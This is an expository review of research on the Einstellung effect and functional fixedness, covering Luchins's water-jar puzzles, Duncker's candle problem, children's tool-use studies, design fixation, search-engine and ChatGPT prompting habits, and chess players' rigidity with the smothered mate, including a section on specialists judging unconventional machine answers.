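# The Einstellung effect and expert rigidity in solving problems and judging solutions

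## Mental set, expertise and the problem of judging unfamiliar answers

A cook who has found a good way to peel garlic does not try other methods every time a recipe calls for a clove. The habit saves time and usually does no harm, but it can keep the cook from finding a better method. Similarly, a chess player who spots a well-known route to checkmate in five moves may look for a shorter one and still miss a checkmate in three on the same board. Both examples come from *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, a Scientific American article by the psychologists Merim Bilalić and Peter McLeod.

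The Einstellung effect (from the German word for "attitude"), or mental set, occurs when a familiar solution comes to mind first and keeps a person from finding a better one. The American psychologist Abraham Luchins first demonstrated it in 1942 with arithmetic puzzles about jars of water.

Functional fixedness is narrower than mental set. It means difficulty in seeing that an object can be used for anything but its usual purpose, as when someone who needs a paperweight and has only a hammer keeps looking for a paperweight. Ellis and Reingold (2014), in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, treat the two as related names for the harm that prior knowledge can do to problem solving. The two differ in what has become habitual, which is the use of an object in functional fixedness and a way of solving a class of problems in a mental set. Ellis and Reingold also mention negative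 transfer, where an old association between a cue and a response interferes with a new one. People often notice negative transfer because their performance suffers. A mental set is harder to notice, as Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) point out in *Inflexibility of Experts*, because the familiar method still produces an answer and the solver has no reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

Explanations of the effect use the concept of a schema, an organised body of knowledge in memory that, once activated, directs attention to what fits it. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, illustrate it with a passage that Bransford and Johnson published in 1972. The passage describes arranging things into groups, not doing too many at once, and having to repeat the process before long. Most people who read it without being told the topic remember little of it. People who learn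 beforehand that it is about doing the laundry remember the main steps in the right order. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, propose that the mechanism that helps these readers can also hinder problem solvers, because familiar features activate a schema and the solver then overlooks whatever does not fit it.

*Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* distinguishes the short-term mental set that people form by practising one method repeatedly from the long-term set that comes with knowledge of a field. Luchins's volunteers formed a short-term set during the experiment, while a chess master starts an experiment with a long-term set that may be decades old.

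### Who counts as an expert

In *Expertise*, Bourne, Kole and Healy (2014) use the word in its strictest sense, for exceptionally high performance on a task or in a field. Larrick and Feiler add that the performance must be reproducible, since anyone can get lucky over a few trials, and that expertise holds only within its own domain. They insist on results because an astrologer may reason fluently and consistently about the stars yet make predictions that bear no relation to what happens. Chess suits this strict usage unusually well because serious competitors have an Elo rating, which measures their chess strength from their results against rated opponents.

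Few professions have anything comparable, so researchers often fall back on job titles and years of service. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of eye-tracking research in which six of the eight radiology studies defined expertise solely by professional level, years of experience or both. Larrick and Feiler say top performance takes roughly ten years or 10,000 hours of practice, though some chess players have become grandmasters after about 3,000 hours. They treat practice as necessary but not sufficient, because people who keep meeting only easy cases stop improving.

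Professional standing may be a poor substitute for measured skill. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested this in six workshops with 123 specialists from fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. The participants rated how well they expected one another to do, then answered factual questions from their own field. More experienced people got higher ratings from their peers in every workshop, but the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy, and the correlation between the two was not statistically significant in any workshop. The groups were small and answered only five to ten questions each, so a modest link could have gone undetected. Still, studies that choose experts by reputation may be choosing people who are no more accurate than the rest.

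"Expert" is also used in a purely relative sense, for whoever knows more than the comparison group. Schunn and Nelson (2006) describe one classic study that compared physics faculty with physics graduate students and called the graduate students novices. Another compared undergraduates who had done very well in an introductory course with classmates who had done much less well, and treated the stronger students as experts. The "novices" in Sheridan and Reingold's (2013) *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* were active but unrated club players.

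These points bear on whether rigidity grows or shrinks with expertise. If the experts in a study are long-serving people of middling skill, their rigidity may come from routine and tell us little about skill. A study that compares only two levels of skill also cannot show what happens above or below them. It could not detect, for example, a rise in rigidity from beginner to competent practitioner followed by a fall towards the very top.

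Hecht and Proffitt (1995) tested waitresses and bartenders, who carry full glasses for a living, on judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. Bilalić and colleagues (2008) object that such people are experts in serving drinks, not in this task, and they say much the same about bridge players under altered rules and baseball enthusiasts solving word puzzles. This is a good objection to the claim that experts are rigid in their own field. It is a weaker objection to the claim that knowledge from one task can hamper a person in a related one, and professionals do face related tasks.

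### Two-solution and one-solution problems

Someone who overlooks a better solution may not know it. Most experiments on the Einstellung effect check for this with a design that goes back to Luchins. The researcher first presents a two-solution problem (Luchins called it the critical problem), which allows both the familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. The researcher then alters the problem so that only the less familiar solution works, which makes it a one-solution problem (his extinction problem). In chess, moving one piece can be enough to do this.

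A player who misses the better solution in the two-solution problem but finds it in the one-solution problem evidently had the knowledge to find it. The difference between the two attempts was the presence of the familiar solution, so it is reasonable to attribute the earlier failure to it.

If someone finds the better solution only once the familiar method no longer works, it is reasonable to infer that the familiar method had been blocking it. The inference is not conclusive, because she has also spent more time with the problem by then. A careful study therefore adds a control group that sees only the one-solution problem, where the familiar method fails. If this group solves it readily, the better solution was not especially hard to find. The control group is also needed to interpret failures on the one-solution problem. Many of Luchins's volunteers failed it and declared it insoluble,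 which on its own would suggest that the problem was simply hard. But people who came to it fresh succeeded, which suggests that the old method was still getting in the way after it had stopped working.

Bilalić and colleagues note in the 2008 paper that Saariluoma (1990), in earlier chess experiments, did not follow up with a one-solution problem for the players who failed. Without this step, nobody could tell whether a well-known checkmate had distracted those players or whether they did not know the other idea.

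Another possible explanation is that the solver was satisfied with the first answer. Stopping at an answer that works is often sensible, but it differs from searching for a better one and failing to see it. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by telling participants to find the shortest or best solution, giving them enough time, and asking them to think aloud, so that a recording shows whether they kept searching. Saariluoma asked his players to find a checkmate as fast as possible, which left them little chance to look further.

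### Finding, checking and predicting

The design just described tests whether people can *find* a solution. Judging a solution is a different task, and it takes two forms. A judge may *check* someone else's solution by working through it to see whether it is correct. If nobody can yet tell by inspection whether the solution will work, the judge may have to *predict* whether it will.

Sheridan and Reingold's chess study involved both finding solutions and checking them. Its 34 participants had to find the best move in each position. To score their answers, the researchers asked three International Masters and two Grandmasters who had not taken part to rate every chosen move from 1 (a blunder) to 10 (very strong). They also consulted two chess programs. The raters did not have to think of the moves themselves.

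In the Einstellung effect, a familiar idea keeps a better one from coming to mind. Showing specialists the better solution removes this obstacle, so they may recognise its merit at once even if they would never have found it themselves. Their failure to find a solution is therefore weak evidence that they could not check it.

The Einstellung effect may also impair experts when they check answers. Bilalić and colleagues defined the effect in 2008 as an inability to *choose* the better, less familiar solution, and in 2010 as a familiar idea preventing people from *considering* alternatives, which is a different failure. In one of their 2008 experiments, most of the players mentioned the right plan aloud but discarded it because they judged it to be bad. A specialist looking at somebody else's answer could make the same mistake, for instance by noticing a feature that normally rules such an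 answer out and missing the details that make this case an exception.

Judging an answer is harder when it requires prediction. A judge can verify a checkmate in three by playing through the opponent's replies on a board. A doctor deciding whether an unusual treatment will help a patient has no such procedure and must rely on experience of how similar treatments turned out. According to Larrick and Feiler, experience teaches people to judge well only if the task is predictable and feedback is quick and accurate. Weather forecasters, whom Burgman and colleagues cite, work under these conditions and learn within days whether they were right.

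Those conditions are hard to meet for unconventional solutions, meaning solutions, correct or not, that trained practitioners would not normally propose. Practitioners have seldom tried such solutions, so they have had few chances to learn which ones succeed. A long and excellent record of predicting how ordinary solutions turn out may be a poor guide to how well a practitioner can judge unconventional ones.

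Skill at finding solutions also doesn't guarantee skill at judging them. Larrick and Feiler, who regard teaching as a separate form of expertise, write that experts lose awareness of a skill's steps as it becomes automatic, so they can be very good at a task and bad at explaining it. Judging other people's work may or may not resemble teaching in this respect. An Elo rating measures how well a player chooses moves, and only indirectly how well that player would assess someone else's idea.

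### Specialists as judges of machine answers

The distinction matters in practice because developers of artificial intelligence rely on specialists' judgments. They ask doctors, programmers or mathematicians to grade a system's answers, then use such grades to estimate how good the system is and to train it to produce more of the kind of answers the graders preferred. Some correct machine solutions look unlike anything the specialists would produce. If specialists tend to reject these solutions, evaluations will understate what the system can do, and training will push it back towards conventional ones. If specialists are too easily impressed by novelty, they will accept wrong answers.

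Counting the correct answers a specialist rejects does not show why she rejects them. Suppose she sees 100 unconventional solutions, 50 of them correct, and accepts 30 of the correct ones. If she also accepts 30 of the 50 incorrect ones, she cannot tell good from bad. If she accepts none of the incorrect ones, she separates the two rather well but is strict. In both cases she has rejected 20 correct solutions. Psychologists call a judge's ability to separate correct from incorrect solutions, whatever her general readiness to accept, sensitivity. They call the amount of evidence she requires before accepting a solution her criterion. A developer could ask an overly strict judge to relax her criterion, but that would not help a judge who lacks sensitivity.

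The question is whether specialists judge unconventional machine solutions less accurately than conventional ones. A direct test would give the same specialists correct and incorrect solutions of both kinds, and would establish correctness without relying on the specialists' own opinion. Experiments on mental set instead mostly measure whether a person comes up with the better solution unaided.

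## The water-jar experiments

In Luchins's puzzles, a person has three jars (A, B and C), an unlimited supply of water and a target amount to measure out. The jars have no markings, so the only way to reach the target is to fill them and pour from one into another. Suppose A holds 21 units, B holds 127, C holds 3, and the target is 100. The solver fills B, then pours from it into A until A is full, which leaves 106 in B. Filling C from B twice removes 6 more and leaves 100. The formula for this method is B − A − 2C.

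Luchins began with a sample problem, followed by five practice problems that the formula B − A − 2C solves. The next two were two-solution problems. In the first, jars A, B and C hold 23, 49 and 3 units, and the target is 20. The trained method works (49 − 23 − 6 = 20), but so does filling A and pouring from it into C once (23 − 3 = 20). A one-solution problem followed, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The trained method fails here, since 76 − 28 − 6 = 42, but A − C gives 25. The series ended with two more two-solution problems.

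| Problem | A | B | C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first practice problem) | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | none intended |
| 7 (two-solution) | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| 8 (two-solution) | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C |
| 9 (one-solution) | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |
| 10 (two-solution) | 18 | 48 | 4 | 22 | 22 | A + C |
| 11 (two-solution) | 14 | 36 | 8 | 6 | 6 | A − C |

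Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, traces the idea behind Luchins's 1942 monograph to unpublished experiments that the psychologists Zener and Duncker ran in Berlin between 1925 and 1930. Luchins took the idea much further and tested thousands of people of all ages and levels of schooling.

According to Bilalić and colleagues' summary, over 80% of the people who had done the practice problems missed the shortcut in the two-solution problems, and 64% failed the one-solution problem. In a control group that skipped the practice, which Luchins and Edith Luchins described in 1959, only 5% failed the one-solution problem. The share who missed the shortcut varied with the people tested. In one of Luchins's studies of college freshmen, quoted by Shulman, 77% of the answers to the first two of the two-solution problems used the long method. Luchins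 blamed habit and, in a passage reproduced by the software company Psychology Software Tools, wrote of cases where "the habit masters the individual".

The gap between 64% and 5% probably overstates the harm done by practising the long method. The control group started with the two-solution problems, and many of them used the shortcut there, so they had just practised the kind of answer that the one-solution problem needed.

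### How much practice it takes

Luchins believed that one practice problem was enough to produce the effect and that more made no difference, but he offered no systematic evidence. Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested this in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* by randomly assigning undergraduates to solve 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems before Luchins's last five. They excluded 16 people who had already heard of the jar problems and 10 more because of errors in the procedure, leaving 81 participants, about 14 per condition.

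| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the shortcut on both of the first two two-solution problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the one-solution problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the shortcut on both of the last two two-solution problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

Crooks and McNeil conclude that Luchins was wrong, since flexibility fell as practice increased. Their figures support him more than that conclusion suggests. On the first two two-solution problems, most of the loss of flexibility came from the first practice problem, which cut use of the shortcut from 76% to 22%. Heavier practice mattered more for whether people could escape the set. Nearly everyone solved the one-solution problem after ten or fewer practice problems, but fewer than half did after forty.

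Fatigue or boredom could explain part of this, because the people with forty practice problems had worked longer, but Crooks and McNeil doubt that either explains much. Total time never differed by more than half an hour, and people were faster on their fortieth practice problem than on their first.

Crooks and McNeil's results also differ from Luchins's. After five practice problems, 64% of his volunteers failed the one-solution problem, but none of theirs did. Their students worked at their own pace, and according to Shulman, Luchins found that people under time pressure clung more to the long method, so pace may partly explain the difference. Missing a shortcut while the old method still works seems to be a more dependable result than staying stuck after it has failed.

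A Japanese study, *同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* (2006; roughly, "Fifteen years of change among students of the same faculty on the same problem"), found a similar effect with fewer practice problems. It used a version of the task that corrected for accidental solutions in Luchins's list. Luchins's first practice problem can also be solved by B − 9C, since 127 − 27 = 100, and his eighth by filling the 3-unit jar six times to get 18. On the corrected version, 27 of 39 science students in 1988 used the shortcut on both test problems without practice, compared with 21 of 49 after two practice problems and 9 of 41 after four. In 2003 the numbers were 13 of 30, 2 of 31 and 1 of 31. In both years, a smaller share of students used the shortcut on both problems after practice, but in 2003 more than half failed to do so even without practice, so some of the people who miss a shortcut after practice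 would have missed it anyway.

### Is it just sensible to repeat what works?

Someone who has solved five problems with one method has good reason to try it on the sixth, because looking for a shortcut takes time and there may not be one. Shulman raised this objection in his master's thesis at McGill University. He thought a practised person could apply the long method in a few seconds and would probably lose time by looking for something better. The long method was slower than he thought, since Crooks and McNeil's students still averaged 18 seconds on their fortieth practice problem. But a shortcut certainly saved little time on any one problem.

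Some people do reason this way. *Rule-Governed Performance and Sensitivity to Contingencies* describes an experiment with six jar problems, the last three of which also had simpler solutions. The experimenters told one group that a single elaborate formula would solve all six. People in this group worked quickly and kept to the formula, citing its speed and convenience. Calling them blind would be odd, because they were acting on true information.

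The one-solution problem partly answers the objection. B − A − 2C gives 42 instead of 25, so a person who sticks with it and fails to find 28 − 3 is not saving effort in any useful sense. This covers only the people who fail, though. Someone who takes the long way on the two-solution problems and then solves the one-solution problem at once may have been saving effort all along. A volunteer who gives up on the one-solution problem may simply not care enough to continue.

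Shulman's own answer was to make the long method unpleasant. He had students trace mazes in pencil while seeing the paper only in a mirror. Tracing the long zigzag path this way took some students up to ten minutes on the first maze, and some began to sweat. The short path was a single upward stroke that took a few seconds. In the first six mazes, a barrier blocked the short path just before the goal. Both paths were open in the next two mazes, and only the short path was open in the ninth. Shulman asked the students to work quickly and smoothly, so they had good reason to prefer the short path.

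Of the 22 students who began with the mirror, 20 took the long zigzag path in the first maze where the short path was also open, and 19 did so in the second. In the one-solution maze, 15 still set off along the long path, and most of them drew straight through the barrier without noticing. Afterwards, the students who had kept to the long path said they had not seen the open short one and were amazed to have missed it. In a second group of 22, who traced the same mazes without a mirror, 19 took the long path in the first maze, 12 in the second and 7 in the one-solution maze.

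If people repeat a method to save effort, they should abandon it sooner when it costs them more. Shulman found the reverse. His comparison isn't clean, because the mirror also kept people busy with the movements of their own hands, which is how he explained the result himself. Still, it is hard to see any thrift in struggling along a zigzag when one stroke would do. The students' amazement also bears on the difference between finding a solution and judging one. They had failed to find the short path, but they needed no persuading that it was better once they knew about it. (A maze is about as easy to check as a solution can be.)

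In an experiment from *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition*, 32 participants had to remove part of a Chinese character so that a different real character remained. They could remove a whole component, which was the familiar method, or a single stroke. On problems with two solutions, the experimenters showed each character a second time and asked for another answer, so participants could not simply settle for a satisfactory first one. Participants found the stroke solution less often and more slowly after practising the familiar method on five to eight characters than after practising it on one. They could still press a key to say that they saw no second answer, so a lack of effort remains a possible explanation. In a further experiment with one-solution problems, the extra practice slowed people down but did not make them less accurate.

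Eye movements give a better idea of what happens while the old method still works. Ninomiya, Terai and Miwa (2022), in *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure*, showed students five jars in a row on a screen. With jars of 65, 63, 79, 24 and 41 and a target of 14, the trained method was to subtract the last two jars from the middle one (79 − 24 − 41), and the shortcut was to subtract the first jar from the middle one (79 − 65). After eight problems that required the trained method, the students were given 50 that could be solved either way. Of the 46 students in the main analysis, 31 eventually noticed the shortcut.

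The researchers then compared the eye movements of 21 finders and 15 non-finders. Early in the task, the two groups spent similar shares of their viewing time, 14% and 16%, on the left-hand side of the screen, which showed the jars that the trained method never used. In the two problems just before they reported the shortcut, the finders still gave this area 11 to 12% of their time while answering with the trained method. The non-finders gave it 3% at a comparable point. The finders therefore narrowed their gaze less as the trained method kept working. Looking at the unused jars may not have caused the discovery, since a bored or curious student might be more likely both to look at them and to find the shortcut.

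These results suggest that the same habit can be both economical and blinding. Ignoring two jars that have been useless eight times in a row is a reasonable way to save attention, but it also means the person is no longer looking at them when one becomes useful.

### Who forms a set

In *Two text-based interventions on rigid problem solving in the water jugs test*, Wind (2013) found that age, sex, experience with puzzles and self-reported self-regulation were unrelated to rigidity among 76 people, though a sample of that size could miss a weak link. Circumstances may matter more than these characteristics. Shulman describes a 1950 doctoral thesis by Robert Harris, who put people under stress by criticising them or giving them an impossible problem. The stressed participants were no more likely than others to use the long method on a problem with two solutions, but they were more rigid on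 a problem with one solution, where Harris measured rigidity by how long they took to find the answer.

How a person learned a method also affects whether they keep using it, at least in childhood. Vieira, Pope-Caldwell and colleagues (2025), in *Social learning leads to inflexible strategy use in children across three societies*, tested 157 children, mostly aged 4 to 14, from the BaYaka and Bandongo peoples of the Republic of the Congo and from Germany. In one of the four games, a child removed two pins and lifted a clear lid to get a ball out of a box. Later a hollow frame replaced the lid, so the child could reach straight in. Some children had worked out the long method themselves, and others had watched an adult demonstrate it. In both problem-solving games, and in all three societies, the children who had watched an adult were more likely to keep using the long method. The results were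 less consistent in the two games about finding a route.

In Vieira and colleagues' problem-solving games, the BaYaka children became more rigid with age, as the researchers had expected of children everywhere. The German children became more flexible, and the Bandongo children showed no clear change while the old method still worked.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Accessibility Is Associated with Reduced Experience-Induced Heuristic Fixation*, asked whether richer knowledge protects people from the effect. Their 30 participants looked for a Chinese character that would form a word with each of three others, after earlier problems had repeatedly led them to a different character. This preparation cut correct answers from 41% to 25%. More repetition hurt performance further only when the correct character was weakly linked to the clues, which suggests that people can think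 of a strongly linked answer despite the preparation. But the problems with strongly linked answers were also easier, and the researchers found no significant difference when they directly compared how much the preparation hurt performance on the two kinds of problem.

### A few minutes of practice and years of work

Bilalić and colleagues object that nobody becomes an expert by solving a handful of jar problems. Luchins's volunteers had learned one formula, and he had chosen practice problems that it always solved, so they had no chance to learn when it would fail. An expert has usually learned several methods and has seen them fail. According to the theories of chess skill that Bilalić and colleagues draw on, players learn to make finer distinctions between positions as they improve, which should help them notice when a familiar method is wrong.

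A mental set that forms within minutes can disappear just as quickly. When Shulman's students went straight on to a second series of mazes, only one person in each group of 22 went back to the long path. The students remembered the earlier trick and watched for the open short path. A habit that a professional has relied on for twenty years may be harder to break.

The decline in flexibility that Crooks and McNeil found over forty problems also cannot be assumed to continue over a career. They discuss a theory that flexibility first falls with practice and then recovers, because a method that has become automatic leaves the mind free to reflect. They saw no recovery, but they note that forty problems may have been too few to produce one.

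## The candle box and functional fixedness

Luchins had to train his volunteers before they would overlook a shortcut. The German psychologist Karl Duncker got a similar result without any training, because he relied on something people already knew, which was what a box is for. In his candle problem, which he published in 1935, a person has a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and has to fix the candle to a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall as a small shelf and stick the candle onto it with melted wax. People found this extremely difficult, according to Öllinger, Meissner and colleagues (2017), in *Expectation Violation in Political Decision Making*. (Duncker's original task, as Preis describes it in a student thesis, was to hang three lighted candles on a door, with small boxes among the materials.)

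Duncker thought that people saw the box as a container and so did not think of using it as a shelf. To test this, he gave two groups the same objects and the same goal, but one group got the box full of tacks and the other got the box and the tacks separately. People who got the full box were less likely to use it as a shelf and slower to think of it.

Duncker tested few people and reported no significance tests. In 1952 R. E. Adamson repeated three of Duncker's problems with a larger sample and better controls. The key object was a box in one problem, a gimlet (a small hand tool for boring holes) in another and a paper clip in the third. In all three, people who had first encountered the object in its normal use took longer to find the solution.

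German and Defeyter (2000), in *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*, describe one account of what goes wrong. Someone who needs a support for a candle searches memory for things that are flat and sturdy. A box is both, but a person who sees it as a container is thinking of other properties, such as the fact that it opens and shuts. To get any further, she has to describe the box to herself in a different way. (The generic-parts technique, a method for overcoming fixedness, tries to bring about this step.)

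In the candle problem, people are fixed on what an object is for, so they don't need to practise a method in the laboratory first. Putting a few tacks in the box is enough. The contrast with the jar problems is smaller than it looks, because a single practice problem made most of Crooks and McNeil's students miss the shortcut, and Duncker's volunteers had seen boxes used as containers all their lives.

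A person solving the candle problem is also more likely to know that she is stuck than a person solving Luchins's problems, because leaving the tacks in the box does not help hold up the candle. Settling for a good enough answer is therefore a less plausible explanation of Duncker's result than of Luchins's.

The candle problem tests whether people find a solution. Defeyter and German (2003), in *Acquiring an understanding of design*, write that adults find using the box as a shelf obvious when the box comes empty. This suggests that people struggle to think of the shelf but would readily see its merit if somebody proposed it.

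### Is knowledge the cause?

If knowing what boxes are for causes the trouble, people who know less about boxes should do better. German and Defeyter asked 60 children aged five to seven to help a toy bear reach a high shelf. The bear had building blocks, a box and some useless things such as a coin and an eraser. A tower of blocks alone was too low, so the child had to turn the box over and build on top of it. Half the children found the other objects inside the box, and half found them next to it.

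When the objects lay next to the box, seven-year-olds who used the box took 29 seconds on average, compared with 56 for five-year-olds. When the objects lay inside it, the seven-year-olds took 115 seconds and the five-year-olds took 45. These averages are imprecise because each group had only ten children, and only four of the seven-year-olds with the full box used it. But German and Defeyter found the same pattern when they repeated the task with 100 more children. Among the five-year-olds, 64% used the box when it was full and 65% when it was not. Among the seven-year-olds, 18% used it when it was full and 89% when it was not.

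German and Defeyter doubt the explanation that the five-year-olds did not yet think of boxes as containers, because children can describe what everyday objects are for by the age of four. They suggest instead that young children have a looser idea of what "for" means. In earlier studies, researchers told people about an object that one person had made to trap bugs and another now used to collect raindrops. Adults mostly said it was for trapping bugs. In one of these studies, five-year-olds chose the two uses equally often.

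To separate the two explanations, Defeyter and German tested children with both familiar objects and invented ones that no child had seen before. A toy was stuck in the middle of a clear tube, and the child had to push it out with a long, thin stick. The stick was a pencil or a drinking straw in one experiment, and an invented object in the other, either a rod that lit up a cup or a stick that made a box play a tone. Half the children first watched the experimenter use these objects in the normal way. Each experiment had six groups of 20 children, and the table gives the share who tried the right stick first.

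| | Age 5 | Age 6 | Age 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects, normal use shown | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Familiar objects, normal use not shown | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Invented objects, normal use shown | 75% | 35% | 40% |
| Invented objects, normal use not shown | 75% | 95% | 80% |

All the children who watched a demonstration could say afterwards what the objects were for, though they had learned this only minutes before in the case of the invented objects. The demonstration made the six- and seven-year-olds much less likely to try the right stick, but not the five-year-olds. Fixedness therefore does not require long experience with an object. Knowing its purpose still matters, because the older children did well when they had not seen what the stick was for. Defeyter and German conclude that such knowledge gets in the way only once a person regards an object's intended purpose as part of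 what the object is, which they think happens at around six.

Another possibility is that older children are better at guessing what an adult wants. After watching the experimenter make light with a rod, a seven-year-old might have thought that the rod was reserved for making light, even though she had heard that she could use anything. The results also don't prove that five-year-olds are immune. With familiar objects, their score fell from 80% to 60% after the demonstration, which could be chance or a weaker form of the same effect.

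The tube experiments do not clearly show that fixedness keeps growing once it has appeared. With familiar objects, the demonstration lowered the seven-year-olds' score by 55 percentage points and the six-year-olds' by 40. With invented objects, it lowered the seven-year-olds' score by 40 points and the six-year-olds' by 60. With only 20 children in each group, neither difference is strong evidence.

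Adults in industrial societies live among objects with narrow purposes, such as staple guns and olive pitters, and this might teach them to see only one use per object. German and Clark Barrett tested the idea in *Functional Fixedness in a Technologically Sparse Culture* (2005) with the Shuar, who live by hunting and growing food in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The Shuar have machetes, cooking pots and fishhooks but few specialised devices, and they put their tools to many uses.

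The 29 participants, aged 12 to 25, came from two villages. One of their tasks, the box task, was much like the bear's. In the other, they had to bridge a toy river, and a spoon was the only object long enough. Participants who found the spoon in a cup of rice took longer to pick it up and to finish than those who found it beside the cup. In the box task, participants who got the full box also took longer to pick it up, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and their finishing times did not differ reliably from the others'.

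These results suggest that fixedness does not depend on growing up among hundreds of specialised objects. The study had no comparison group from an industrial society, so it cannot show whether the Shuar are less prone to fixedness than other people. The participants also knew what boxes and spoons were for, so the study tested the effect of having fewer objects around rather than knowing nothing about them.

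### Designers and flawed examples

People can also get stuck on someone else's solution. In 1991 Jansson and Smith published the first experiments on what they called design fixation, a "blind adherence to a set of ideas" that limits what a designer comes up with. *Design fixation* describes two of their tasks, designing a bicycle rack and designing a device that would let blind people measure ingredients when cooking. A third was to design a disposable coffee cup that would not spill. Student designers worked alone, some with only the instructions and others also with a picture of an existing solution.

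Many ideas from designers who had seen a picture of an example repeated its features, including some that *Idea fixation in design* describes as plainly bad. Oppenheimer and Patterson (2025) report in *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* that designers who had seen no example did not produce the same flaws. The flaws therefore seem to have come from the picture, not the difficulty of the task.

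Oppenheimer and Patterson cite a 1993 experiment in which Smith and colleagues asked people to come up with creative ideas. People copied the examples they were shown just as much when the researchers told them not to. This counts against the explanation that people copy an example as a hint, because they reasonably assume the experimenter thinks it is a good one.

The designers had the flaw in front of them and did not reject it, which is closer to a failure of judgment than anything in the candle problem. But they were asked to produce ideas, not to assess the example. If someone had asked them what was wrong with the pictured coffee cup, they might have spotted the flaw at once.

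### Ideas from a search engine

A search engine can show many people the same examples. Oppenheimer and Patterson gave undergraduates three minutes to list as many uses as they could for an umbrella or a shield. They told about half to use Google and the rest to work without it. The analysis covered 244 people. At the time, Google's first result for umbrellas was a page listing ten uses, while a search for shields turned up only two uses.

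Individuals with Google listed an average of 9.7 uses for an umbrella, compared with 7.8 for those without it. For shields, Google made no significant difference. The researchers then pooled the lists of randomly chosen participants, as if they had been working in groups, and counted the different uses in each pool. For umbrellas, small groups did better with Google, but groups of nine or more did better without it. The Google users had often found the same ideas. Of the 68 people who searched for umbrella uses, 13 began their lists with the same three uses in the same order.

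This explanation does not work for shields. Google searches turned up little that helped, and people who used Google tended to give rarer answers than those who didn't, yet their pooled lists still contained fewer different uses. They may have lost time on fruitless searches.

Oppenheimer and Patterson also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Oliva and Storm, in which 297 people listed up to five uses for each of four objects. Five assistants independently sorted the answers into distinct uses. Larger groups did better without Google for all four objects, whichever assistant's sorting the researchers used. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on how one person sorted the answers, but all five assistants sorted the same answers, so their agreement doesn't amount to five separate experiments.

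The evidence on quality is weaker. In the umbrella and shield experiment, two people rated how new, effective and creative each idea was, but they disagreed so much that the researchers analysed their ratings separately. Groups without Google did better more often than not, but the result depended on the rater, the object and how high a rating an idea needed to count as good.

It is also unclear how much of this is fixation. Someone who copies ten uses from a website in three minutes may be able to think of others but want to save time, like some of the people who kept to the long method with the jars. The experiment shows that people with the same source of ideas end up with similar lists, but not that the source stopped any of them from thinking of something else.

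### Fixed ideas about what a chatbot is for

People can also have fixed ideas about what a machine is for. In *Trapped by Expectations*, Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025) had 450 people, recruited online, use ChatGPT to work through a decision. One task was to rank three diets by their health effects, and another was to decide whether cities should use surveillance cameras. Each participant had to send at least four prompts. About 28% had never used ChatGPT, but nearly all had used search engines, and most had used voice assistants such as Alexa.

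People's habits seemed to carry over from the tools they already used. Those with a lot of search engine experience wrote structured, unconversational prompts and changed them very little as they went along. Frequent users of voice assistants tended to give short commands. Frequent users of ChatGPT hedged less and changed their approach more often. Liu and colleagues regard the first two patterns as functional fixedness, because people were treating a conversational system as if it were the older tool they knew.

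The comparison with Duncker's box is loose. Duncker decided who got the full box, whereas Liu and colleagues inferred fixedness from correlations between people's past use of technology and what they did in the chat. People who use search engines a lot may differ from others in age or occupation, and either could affect how they write. A terse prompt is also not necessarily a bad one. To show fixedness in the stricter sense, the researchers would need evidence that a better way of using the system was available and that people's habits kept them from finding it.

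The participants also marked whether each reply exceeded, met or fell short of their expectations. After a disappointing reply, they wrote more detailed prompts with more varied wording. Disappointment may weaken the habit, much as most of Crooks and McNeil's students found the shortcut once the long method had stopped working. Users who get passable answers from their usual kind of prompt have no such reason to try anything else.

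## Chess masters and the smothered mate

Participants in the water-jar and candle experiments had no special skill at those tasks. Chess players can be given problems of a kind they have practised for years, and some of their methods, such as the smothered mate, are so well known that experimenters don't have to teach them first.

A chess game ends in checkmate when one player attacks the other's king and the other has no way to save it. In a smothered mate, the attacking piece is a knight, and the king cannot move because its own pieces stand on the squares around it. Those pieces can't block the attack, because a knight jumps over other pieces. Usually one square beside the king is empty, so the attacker first moves her queen there. The knight protects the queen, so the king can't take it and the opponent has to use a rook. The rook now blocks the king's last escape, and the knight gives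 checkmate. The trick is easy to remember because the attacker gives up her strongest piece to win, and young players learn it early.

In the main position used in this research, White can force a smothered mate in five moves, starting with a queen check that drives the black king into the corner. White can also force a much less familiar mate in three moves, starting with the same check. The queen then moves to the edge of the board and threatens checkmate by taking the pawn in front of the king. Black can't prevent this.

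### Saariluoma's forerunner

The psychologist Pertti Saariluoma applied Luchins's design to chess in 1990. As Bilalić and colleagues describe it, his players first solved four problems by smothered mate and then met one that also had two shorter mates. Ten of the 12 players missed both. Half of them then practised one of the shorter mates and half practised the other. When the players saw the problem with both shorter mates again, each group had a new mental set, using the mate it had just practised and overlooking the other.

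In a further experiment, Saariluoma gave six players problems that had both a familiar solution and a better one. They chose the familiar solution 67% of the time and the better one 11% of the time. Six other players of similar strength got the same problems with one piece moved, so the familiar solution no longer worked, and they found the better one 69% of the time.

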